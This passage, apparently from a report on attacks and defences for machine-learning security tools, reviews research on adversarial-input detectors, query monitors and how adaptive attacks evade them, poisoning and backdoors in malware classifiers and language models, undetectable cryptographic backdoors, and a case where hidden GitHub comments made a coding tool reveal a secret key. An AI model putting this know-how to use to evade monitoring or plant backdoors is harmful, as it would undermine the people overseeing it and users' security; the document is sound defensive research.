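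Knight and Leveson had found a similar problem in ordinary software. Engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.01%. To test whether failures are independent, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write programs for the same simple missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more.

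Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more failed together in 1,255 of the tests, when about 127 would be expected if their failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

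Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. The researchers had concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, but they had not claimed that different versions were useless.

A recent repeat of the experiment supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same problem to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, often because both had used the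 wrong circle in a geometry calculation.

Even so, taking a majority vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, whereas the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed unusual mistakes but not common ones. The number of failures at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, meaning that 5% of programs or groups did at least that badly.

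For a security tool, the mistakes that both models make matter most. These experiments used random inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs that fool both models. A supplier should therefore measure how often real attacks fool both, rather than estimating this by multiplying their separate error rates.

Hoffman suggests that models that use different kinds of information may be harder to deceive than several models that use the same data. One might analyse a program's file while another monitors its behaviour. Text from a video game could fool the first but should not affect the second. Hoffman also notes that Microsoft's antivirus service already combined three monotonic models with other types of defence.

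A reference system with a different design raises more false alerts, because different models disagree more often than identical ones. If two detectors scan a million files a day and disagree on 1% of them, they produce 10,000 alerts a day, far too many for people to check. The supplier could instead run each disputed file automatically in an isolated environment. At 150 seconds a run, the time reported by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, this would need about 18 machines running all day.

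## Can monitoring catch deceptive inputs, or the probing that comes before them?

A clone cannot reveal deceptive inputs, so a supplier that wants to find them needs to either check each input for signs of tampering or watch for the series of queries an attacker sends while developing a deceptive input. Detectors that check single inputs have mostly failed against attackers who know about them. Monitoring for probing has worked better, but researchers have broken several versions of it, and some attackers need very little probing.

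### Detectors for single inputs

Early detectors relied on deceptive inputs being measurably different from ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors on images against three kinds of attacker. One did not know about the detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how it worked but had to develop the attack on a version they had built themselves. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors, and six were much less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them.

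Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on deceptive images. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the image had to be only about 10% larger. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the detectors did badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of those attacks.

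Carlini and Wagner concluded that deceptive inputs did not have to carry the signs these detectors looked for. An attacker who knew about a sign could usually avoid leaving it.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing something is wrong with an image is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to working out what the image originally showed.

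Suppose a detector can cope with any change up to size 8. It labels the original image correctly, and it either labels an altered version correctly or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that gives the right label after any change up to size 4:

1. Show the altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label, which must be right.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the images within a distance of 4 for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original image is within that distance.
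3. Use the detector's label for the image found. That image is at most 4 from the altered image, which is at most 4 from the original. It is therefore at most 8 from the original, and the detector labels every image it accepts within that range correctly.

Tramèr proved that if a detector can handle changes of a given size, a classifier exists that can handle changes half as large. The reverse also holds, so a classifier for changes up to size 4 implies a detector for changes up to size 8. Being able to reject inputs therefore only doubles the size of change a defender can handle.

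However, the search in step 2 would take far too long for a neural network, so someone could build a practical detector without being able to build a practical robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this makes detectors easy to build, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

The proof can also be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under an attack that limited the best existing classifier to 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and some of the adaptive attacks were probably too weak.

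The proof assumes that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions. It does not directly cover an attacker who can add code to a program but cannot remove any, and Tramèr notes that it does not cover patches stuck onto an image either. Detection might be easier in those cases, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

### What newer detectors have achieved

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector that adds a second model, the verifier, to an existing image classifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then learns from deceptive images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. The classifier chooses a label for each image, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. The researchers set the limit so that the system rejected about 5% of ordinary images.

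The verifier was tested against attackers who knew both it and the classifier and tried to fool both. When the attacker could change every pixel slightly, as in the verifier's training, 51% to 58% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. A different attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. About 95% of its images got past the verifier on two of the three image collections, and 38% did on the third.

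Older kinds of detector did considerably worse when attackers changed every pixel slightly. But the improvement came mainly from training the verifier on attacks aimed at it, so this detector is largely another use of adversarial training and has the same weakness against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. The false positive rate is also high. At a gate used by 1,000 employees a day, the detector would wrongly reject about 50.

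Some detectors do well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a detector that compares an image with a fixed set of text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns in how well they match. It worked well on familiar attacks and fairly well on kinds it had not trained on. In the main tests, however, the attacker was trying to fool only the model behind the detector. The ten detectors from 2017 showed that such results can be a poor guide to performance when the attacker also tries to evade the detector.

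### Looking for the probing

An attacker who cannot see inside a model usually has to experiment. The attacker submits an input, looks at the answer, changes the input slightly and tries again, often hundreds or thousands of times. Stateful monitoring looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. The monitor converts each query into a compact fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
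3. If the new query is too similar to earlier ones, the monitor refuses it, bans the account or alerts someone. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.
4. The monitor stores the new fingerprint for later comparisons.

The fingerprint should stay similar when an attacker makes superficial changes. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents one such monitor, notes that comparing raw pixels works poorly when someone rotates or shifts an image. Fingerprints also take up less space than full images.

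Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first monitor of this kind against deceptive inputs. It kept a separate history for each account and measured each new image's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Each detection led to a ban, so the number of detections indicates how many accounts an attacker would need.

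| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates how to change the image, no disguise | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Follows the boundary between classes, no disguise | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimates how to change the image, best disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Prepared partly on a surrogate | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The undisguised attacks triggered a detection about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible because the monitor needed 50 earlier queries for comparison. In the disguised attack, a neural network altered each query so that it looked less like the others but would probably get the same answer. Detections then came about once every 138 queries.

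The monitor made the attacks slower or more expensive, but did not prevent them. Chen and colleagues calculated how much time and money the disguised attack would take if someone used one account and avoided every detection by waiting for the monitor to delete earlier queries. If the monitor kept queries for 100 hours, producing a single deceptive image would take over a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending harmless ones, but at $1.50 per thousand queries the attack would cost about $1,500 instead of $20. Storing the histories would cost the supplier at most $0.14 a month for each user.

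### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Monitoring each account separately is less effective when accounts are easy to obtain, because an attacker with hundreds of them can spread queries so thinly that no single history looks suspicious. Later monitors, such as Blacklight, therefore compared each query with those from all users. Blacklight's developers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded, even with disguised queries.

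*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive attacks on four monitors, including Blacklight and one designed for malware on industrial devices. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against the best monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after several changes to the monitors. The monitors were vulnerable because their visible reactions, such as refusing a query, reveal something about how they judge similarity.

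One response is to examine how the queries in a series relate to one another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker who repeatedly tries variations and builds on the best one produces a branching tree, while ordinary queries form scattered groups. The attack by Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08% of the time against this monitor, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another earlier monitor. The rate was this low even though Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could switch accounts freely.

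These tests used images, and the adaptive attacks predated the new monitor. An attacker who knew that it looked for trees might find a way to hide them. Blacklight also looked secure until someone designed an attack against it.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the order of the model's answers to detect attacks. Their monitor first groups similar queries, using secret random choices to make the comparison harder to predict. It then checks whether the model's confidence scores depend on its earlier scores, as they would if an attacker used each answer to choose the next query. The monitor caught up to 100% of the attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier monitor. It also withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues.

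### The cost in false alarms

Lee and colleagues use a second check because harmless queries can also be similar. A security camera sends many nearly identical frames, which a monitor based only on similarity could mistake for an attack. An antivirus service would face the same problem when thousands of customers scan slightly different versions of a popular program. Comparing queries from all users makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by using many accounts, but it also produces more harmless matches.

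Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that a monitor of this type cannot avoid a trade-off. In their simplest model, the monitor flags a query only if its fingerprint exactly matches an earlier one. They show that

detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − f),

where f is the false positive rate and q is the probability that the attacker's change is large enough to alter a typical image's fingerprint. If q is 50% and f is 0.1%, the monitor can detect at most about 50% of the attacker's queries. If the attacker spreads the queries more widely, so that q is 90%, the limit falls to about 10%. Tests on Blacklight and PIHA showed the same pattern. Spreading queries has a price for the attacker too, because larger changes make the answers less informative.

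The limit applies to each query separately. Even at a detection rate of 10%, the chance that 100 independent queries all go undetected is less than 0.01%. A supplier that bans an account after one detection could still stop most attackers who use a single account. If the supplier only refuses the suspicious query, the attacker still gets nine answers out of ten.

But banning customers after one detection would also ban honest ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Li and colleagues report a rate of 0.04%, which would still mean 400 false alarms for a service that receives a million harmless queries a day. A supplier would probably need to wait for several detections before banning anyone, or use the first one only to start a closer check.

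### MalProtect and malware

Monitors designed for images may not suit malware. An image attack usually makes many tiny changes, but someone disguising a malicious program can add a large block of harmless code in one step, which makes consecutive queries look quite different.

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several warning signs of an attack. It checks whether a program has unusually many features and how similar it is to earlier queries. It also counts the features that the program shares with an earlier query, because the malicious core has to stay the same throughout an attack. Finally, it measures how well a neural network trained on legitimate queries can reconstruct the program from a compressed version, which is difficult if the program is unusual. A small model uses these measurements to predict whether an attack is under way. The reconstruction measure influenced its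 predictions more than similarity or any other measure did.

When MalProtect detects an attack, it labels the program as malware. Since the attacker is sending malware anyway, the label looks like an ordinary verdict and reveals less than a ban or a refusal would.

Rashid and Such tested it on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs, with six underlying detectors. When the attacker could see only the verdicts, the highest evasion rate was about 18%, compared with more than 60% in most cases for earlier stateful defences. When the attacker also had the detector's training data, the highest rate was about 20%. These are peak rates, and some averages were closer. On the Windows collection, attackers with the training data got past one earlier monitor, PRADA, only 19.3% of the time on average, but PRADA also flagged a great many harmless programs.

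The main tests were not adaptive, since the attackers did not know about MalProtect. Rashid and Such also ran one adaptive test, where the attacker knew exactly how MalProtect worked, and evasion did not rise significantly. This is encouraging, but the test used only a feature-space attack, the two Android collections and one underlying detector. The attacker also followed a fixed strategy of adding fewer features at a time and removing others, instead of searching directly for inputs that would fool every part of the system.

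MalProtect's memory also held only 10,000 queries from all users. A service scanning a million files a day would fill it in about 14 minutes, so an attacker who waited longer than that between attempts would leave no earlier attempt to compare. In the tests, checking a full memory took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the worst case, and the time grew in proportion to the number of queries. At that rate, checking each file against a whole day of the service's queries would take 40 to 60 seconds, unless the supplier found a faster way to search them.

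### When there is little or no probing to see

A monitor has to see a series of queries, but some attacks need very few. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that a memory of only 50 queries was enough to catch a standard attack, usually at its second query, unless the first altered input had already succeeded. The Android attack REPLICANT needed an average of 7.4 queries. Chen and colleagues' monitor could not have reacted by then, because it needed 50 queries before its first comparison. MalProtect might have reacted in time, since it typically detected attacks after two to seven queries.

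An attacker who practises offline on a surrogate model may send no suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring queries cannot detect this practice, and suggest combining monitoring with adversarial training. In their test, adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack prepared on another model from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's ordinary error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%. Monitoring also cannot detect practice by an attacker who runs a copy of the product on a disconnected computer, as is possible with some antivirus software.

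Some attackers also do not need to disguise a particular input. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right 92% of the time, so an attacker who wanted any misclassified image could expect to find one after trying about 13 unaltered images. A criminal with many different malicious programs can send them all and use whichever gets through. These queries have little in common, so a monitor that looks for similar queries would miss them.

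Attacks spread over many accounts also remain hard to counter. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies a related problem, in which people misuse an AI system for hacking by splitting the work among many conversations. Against a large background of harmless traffic, a monitor that connected the conversations caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for one that judged each conversation separately. Both had a false positive rate of 1.47%. The paper concludes that connecting the conversations helps but does not solve the problem.

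### Detecting a campaign

Even an attacker who prepared everything offline may become visible by using the resulting input many times. Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), researchers at the security firm Symantec, make this argument in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* and say that suppliers should look for campaigns instead of trying to recognise isolated deceptive inputs.

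One argument against detectors for single inputs is that anyone who could reliably recognise a model's mistakes would already have used that knowledge to improve the model. In a simple mathematical example, a classifier is right 93% of the time. If a second detector reverses the classifier's decisions on inputs that look difficult, accuracy falls to 79%, because in normal use the classifier is right about most of those inputs. The argument is weaker if the second detector only flags inputs for a person to check, since a false alarm then wastes time instead of causing a wrong decision.

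During a campaign, by contrast, mistakes become common and change the overall pattern of the model's scores. Echauz and colleagues propose tracking the scores of harmless and malicious files separately. When the pattern changes, the supplier sends out a correction that reverses the model's decisions in the score ranges where most of them are now wrong. When the campaign ends, the supplier removes the correction.

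The researchers tested this on a malware detector intended for a device that scans USB drives. They deliberately made the detector fairly weak so that the effects would be easy to see. They added data to files until the detector changed its verdict with high confidence, which produced 512 harmless files that it flagged and 524 malicious ones that it passed. On a combined set of these and 4,000 unaltered files, the detector's performance fell to about the level of guessing. The correction recovered part of the loss. The researchers seem to have calculated it from the same files they used to test it, so it might work less well on new ones.

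The method needs correct labels, which Echauz and colleagues say can take from less than a second to days to arrive. The first victims would therefore have no protection. Without labels, a supplier can look for a campaign by checking whether unusually many files receive uncertain scores, but this would have failed in the malware test because the altered files all received confident scores.

That test also altered about one file in five, a far higher share than most suppliers would see. If an attacker sent 1,000 altered programs to a service that scans a million files a day, they would make up only 0.1% of the traffic. Tracking malicious files separately would make the altered ones much easier to spot. If 1% of the service's files were malicious, about a tenth of those would be altered, which should be noticeable once the labels arrived.

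Attackers can also choose a weaker attack that is harder to detect. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) describes this trade-off for poisoning. The most damaging poisoned examples were so unlike the rest of the data that a simple outlier check could find them, but an attacker could choose less damaging examples that blended in.

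A criminal who wants to infect thousands of computers has to use an attack repeatedly, but someone trying to get into one power station may need only a single file. Campaign detection therefore suits a large antivirus company better than the critical infrastructure that Taddeo and colleagues had in mind.

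## Does building the system in-house keep attackers out?

In-house development, the remaining defence in the 2019 proposal, aims to keep attackers away from the model and its training data before the tool is running and monitoring starts. Taddeo and colleagues claim that it would rule out many attacks that use internet connections to reach models and data, but not every attack. They also want suppliers to develop the models for adversarial training themselves.

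Building the system in-house would stop some outsiders from tampering with a model or stealing it. But most security tools have to learn from files that outsiders supply, and attackers can study a finished product no matter who built it. Requiring in-house development may also change less than it seems to. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) observes that security companies already prefer to train their own models, or to rent the hardware while keeping full control of the software.

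### Tampered models, outside services and theft

A supplier that downloads a ready-made model has to trust whoever built and stored it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers took finished models out of Android apps and added a hidden component that overrode the model's answer when a chosen object appeared in front of the camera. The attack worked in several safety-critical apps and did not require the original training data. A supplier that trains its own models will not receive a tampered model like this from outside, but someone could still alter its model after release.

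Cloud services add risks. The security company Trend Micro reports that it found 1,453 AI models in registries (online stores for packaged software) that had exploitable vulnerabilities. A case it contributed to the catalogue describes an attack that poisoned a model running in the cloud. A supplier that kept its models off such services would avoid these weaknesses. Neither example involves a training company sabotaging a customer's model, which would be much harder to discover.

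Stealing a model makes it easier to evade, because the thief can run white-box attacks on the copy. In one exercise in MITRE ATLAS, a red team (testers who act as attackers) entered a network with a valid account and copied a model and its training data. The team prepared deceptive inputs offline and used them to fool the live system. Moving development in-house would not prevent this unless the company also limited what each account could reach.

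The face-recognition company Clearview AI had a similar weakness. A misconfigured server let anyone register an account, and a security researcher used this to get into the company's private code repository. The repository contained login details for cloud storage, where the researcher found unreleased apps and raw video. Cloud storage made the files reachable from outside, but Clearview itself seems to have made the mistakes that exposed them.

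In-house teams also depend on other people's software. MITRE ATLAS records that someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Some computers installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and it copied login keys and up to 1,000 of the user's files. A team training a model on its own machines could easily have installed it.

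AI coding tools have given attackers a newer route in. In 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that hidden instructions in comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could make an Anthropic coding tool reveal a secret access key. Anthropic fixed the flaw six days after Microsoft reported it. To close every such route, a supplier would have to write or check all the software it uses, which hardly any company could do.

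### Poisoned files in shared feeds

Severi and colleagues say that a good malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless programs are especially hard to collect because customers use many versions of popular software as well as programs written for a single company. Suppliers therefore get many of their files from shared threat-intelligence platforms.

An attacker can use such a platform to plant a backdoor:

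1. The attacker adds a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless programs and submits them.
2. The platform's antivirus engines label these programs harmless, which is correct.
3. The supplier trains on them, and the detector learns to treat the combination as a sign of safety.
4. The attacker adds the same combination to malware, and the detector lets it through.

The attacker never touches the supplier's computers or changes a label, so training in-house does not prevent the attack.

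Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the programs used to train a Windows malware detector (6,000 of 600,000). When they could set features freely, a trigger using 8 of the 2,351 features got more than 97% of the altered malware past a decision-tree model. The model's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

That was a feature-space attack. The researchers could reliably change only 17 features in real programs, and the best attack on the same model then succeeded about 44% of the time. When they ran altered programs in an isolated environment, all the harmless ones kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still worked.

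The researchers then tried to remove the poisoned files before training. The table shows a filter that looks for files unlike the rest. One trigger used values that were rare in the training data, and the other used values that often occurred together in harmless files.

| Detector and trigger | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Harmless files removed |
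|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rare values | 40.7% | 0.8% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Decision trees, common values | 16.8% | 16.3% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, rare values | 59.0% | Under 0.1% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, common values | 15.4% | 19.7% | 175 | 13,289 |

The filter found every file with the rare trigger and almost none with the common one. The attack was much weaker with the common trigger, but about one altered program in six still got through, which may be enough for a criminal with plenty of malware. The filter worked only when it examined just the 32 most important features. When it examined all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

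According to AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, someone has already used an automatic rewriting tool to turn one ransomware sample into many variants and upload them to VirusTotal, a popular file-sharing platform for security companies. Researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same creation time.

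MITRE ATLAS adds that several security companies began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. The detectors were therefore learning from mostly broken files. These files were labelled malicious and the likely harm was confusion or false alarms, which is the reverse of the attack that Severi and colleagues tested. The uploader's aim is also unclear, and Hoffman says only that it may have been an attempt at poisoning.

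Even a supplier that used no outside files could have this problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe monitors for industrial control systems that regularly retrain on the plant's own data, because equipment and readings change over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the monitor later treats a real attack as normal. This matters for the 2019 proposal, which is mainly about critical infrastructure.

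### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker without access to the supplier's model can train a surrogate on the product's outputs. MITRE ATLAS describes a test against Kaspersky's antivirus product, which extracted features on the customer's computer and sent them to a detector in the cloud. Researchers scanned their own collection of files with the product and trained a surrogate on the results. Most of the malware they altered to fool the surrogate also fooled Kaspersky's detector.

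The researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection had even more help, because the product wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it checked. In both cases the attackers needed the product's outputs, which a supplier gives to every customer. Cylance had also developed its product in-house, but Skylight's researchers learned how it worked from public talks, patents and the detailed logs the product could produce.

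*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested whether deceptive inputs transfer between models of the same type and between different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. It also reports black-box attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that deceptive inputs transfer even between models trained on different data.

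The review describes the reasons as unknown, but cites a study suggesting they come from the training data, where different models can learn the same useful but easily altered patterns.

The malware detector in the earlier example flags files that score 3 or more. Suppose the attacker's surrogate subtracts 1.5 points for each harmless-looking feature, while the real detector, trained on different files, subtracts only 1. A malicious program that starts with 6 points gets past the surrogate after three additions, with a score of 1.5, but still scores 3 on the real detector. A fourth addition lowers that score to 2, and the program gets through. The attacker did not need an exact copy because both models subtract points for the same features.

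Security tools are also easier targets in one respect. A malware detector can usually mislabel malware in only one way, as benign, which is what the attacker wants. An attack that transfers to an image classifier with a thousand labels may produce a different wrong label from the one the attacker wanted.

Keeping a tool's design secret still makes it harder for attackers to practise against it. In the REPLICANT tests on Android malware, attacks succeeded less often when the surrogate differed from the target in design and features, though they still worked most of the time. Attackers also cannot buy a tool that an operator builds only for itself. Hoffman cites a report that a Chinese military unit bought foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways past them.

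### A few hundred documents

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each poisoned document contained about 1,700 tokens, an attacker would need roughly 155,000 of them to reach 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer poisoned documents were enough. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of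 every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

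Gibberish is of little use to most attackers, however, and a more complicated backdoor might need more documents. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers add before release. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the speed varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed in.

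A company that builds a phishing filter on a general language model depends on training text that it did not choose and usually cannot inspect. Fine-tuning the model in-house gives the company control over only the last stage of training. It should check its fine-tuning data with particular care, because adding clean examples may not offset the effect of poisoned ones.

The 2019 proposal's rule that suppliers collect their own training data would, if taken literally, exclude nearly every security tool built on a language model. Few companies can train such models, and those that can generally train them on huge amounts of public text.

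It is not clear whether malware detectors behave the same way. Severi and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning in a collection of 600,000 programs, 1% of which is 6,000. In a collection of 100 million, an attacker would need a million files to poison the same share, and someone would probably notice, but 6,000 might be enough if the effect depends on the number of poisoned files instead.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

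In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell applicants a way to trigger it, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they request. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may have no practical way of finding the backdoor, even though it can easily test the model's accuracy.

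One of their methods works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The dishonest company adds a check for a valid signature in the small details of each input, and the model changes its answer when one is present. Without the key, a tester who can only submit inputs has no realistic chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor. Seeing a few triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones. But this guarantee does not cover an inspector who can read the model's internals.

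Another method defeats that inspector too, although the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. Training usually involves random numbers. The company uses the agreed data and algorithm, but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. The bank can examine the model, the training data and the numbers and still not detect the backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

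If a dishonest company could also hide such a backdoor in an adversarially trained model, the model would look exactly like one that resists every attack, but the company could still alter any input to deceive it. A buyer could not rule out the backdoor by measuring the attack success rate.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. Further training may not remove it, since the signature backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. The bank could also require the company to prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers the bank supplied. Producing the proof takes the company much more computing, and this remedy works only if the bank already knows how to train the model and needs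 only computing power from the company.

These results are a strong argument for in-house training, because the attack depends on someone else controlling the training. They also show the limits of in-house training as Taddeo and colleagues define it. A power company that buys a detector is in the same position as the bank, even if the supplier built everything itself. A supplier with a dishonest employee is also in that position, but it could reduce the risk by having several employees contribute to the random numbers, so that no one person chooses them.

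Attackers who can only poison data have less room to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a rule planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic protection. The attacker can plant only a rule that a model can learn from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training.

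Experiments on four language models supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. A supplier that controls its own training can therefore keep outsiders away from the random numbers and the model's parameters, which the known undetectable backdoors use.

The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, but the defender still has to obtain them. The proof also doesn't directly cover the malware attack by Severi and colleagues, in which the attacker altered the files and left the labels correct.

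### What official guidance recommends

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers restrict access to training data, check it for poisoning, and keep records of where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. A supplier can take these measures wherever its data comes from. Vassilev and colleagues are less confident about defending against attackers who control the training code or its settings, and they call designing models that can withstand poisoning through the supply chain a "critical open problem".

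Good records also help after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a wrong decision back to the training examples that caused it. A supplier can use this technique only if it has kept those examples, so a company that curates its own data has an advantage over one that bought a finished model.

MITRE ATLAS, a reference work and not a set of rules, gives more detailed advice. Developers should verify the checksum of every model and dataset, scan model files for code that could run when someone opens them, and sign their inventories of software and AI components. If a tool keeps learning, they should check its training data repeatedly.

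It recommends running models in the cloud instead of on customers' devices, so that attackers cannot examine a copy. This could conflict with keeping everything in-house. A supplier could run the models on its own servers, but a power station that keeps its control network off the internet could not connect to those servers.

### What in-house development costs

The main drawback of building in-house is probably having less data. Hoffman notes that large security companies such as CrowdStrike collect vast amounts of information about threats and may have some of the most effective tools. A company that sees only its own network will miss most new malware until someone uses it against that company. It could test files itself instead of relying on shared labels. Running 100 million programs for 150 seconds each would take 1,000 machines just under six months, and the company would still need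 a source for the programs.

More data does not always make a tool safer for a particular customer. Hoffman notes that a large supplier may train its tools mainly against ordinary criminals, which could leave them weaker against a skilled attacker with one target. If that supplier protects a government network, files from its other customers also influence the model and could give an attacker a way past it. Hoffman argues that defenders should sometimes avoid such dependencies altogether when a failure would be severe enough.

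In-house development also needs specialists. Severi and colleagues say that even screening incoming files takes trained staff and special tools. The company would also need people to design realistic attacks, repeat the adversarial training and investigate alerts. With too few specialists, it would update its detector more slowly, and the Android results showed that detectors become outdated quickly.

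Relying on a small team also increases the damage one dishonest or careless member could do. Zhang and colleagues say that models can be stolen by insiders or through badly configured access, and neither requires an outside supplier. A large company may find it easier to divide the work so that no single person controls all of the data, training and release.

A supplier can get some of the benefits of in-house development without giving up shared data. It could train its own models on files from shared feeds, keep a smaller collection of carefully checked files for testing, and limit how much any one source contributes. This would not stop every poisoned file, but the supplier would still see most of the threats its competitors see.

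None of this research compares an in-house tool with a bought one under the same attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A useful comparison would have to measure both ordinary detection and resistance to a targeted attack. A large supplier's tool might be better at ordinary detection but worse at resisting a targeted attack, and an operator of critical infrastructure would need to know by how much.

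## What has happened to security tools in real use?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments. Public accounts of attacks on working security tools are much rarer, and many of those also describe researchers' tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases that others had called "real-world", mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. It points out that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would want to attempt them in real life. The accounts seldom mention which defences a tool had.

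### Cylance, 2019

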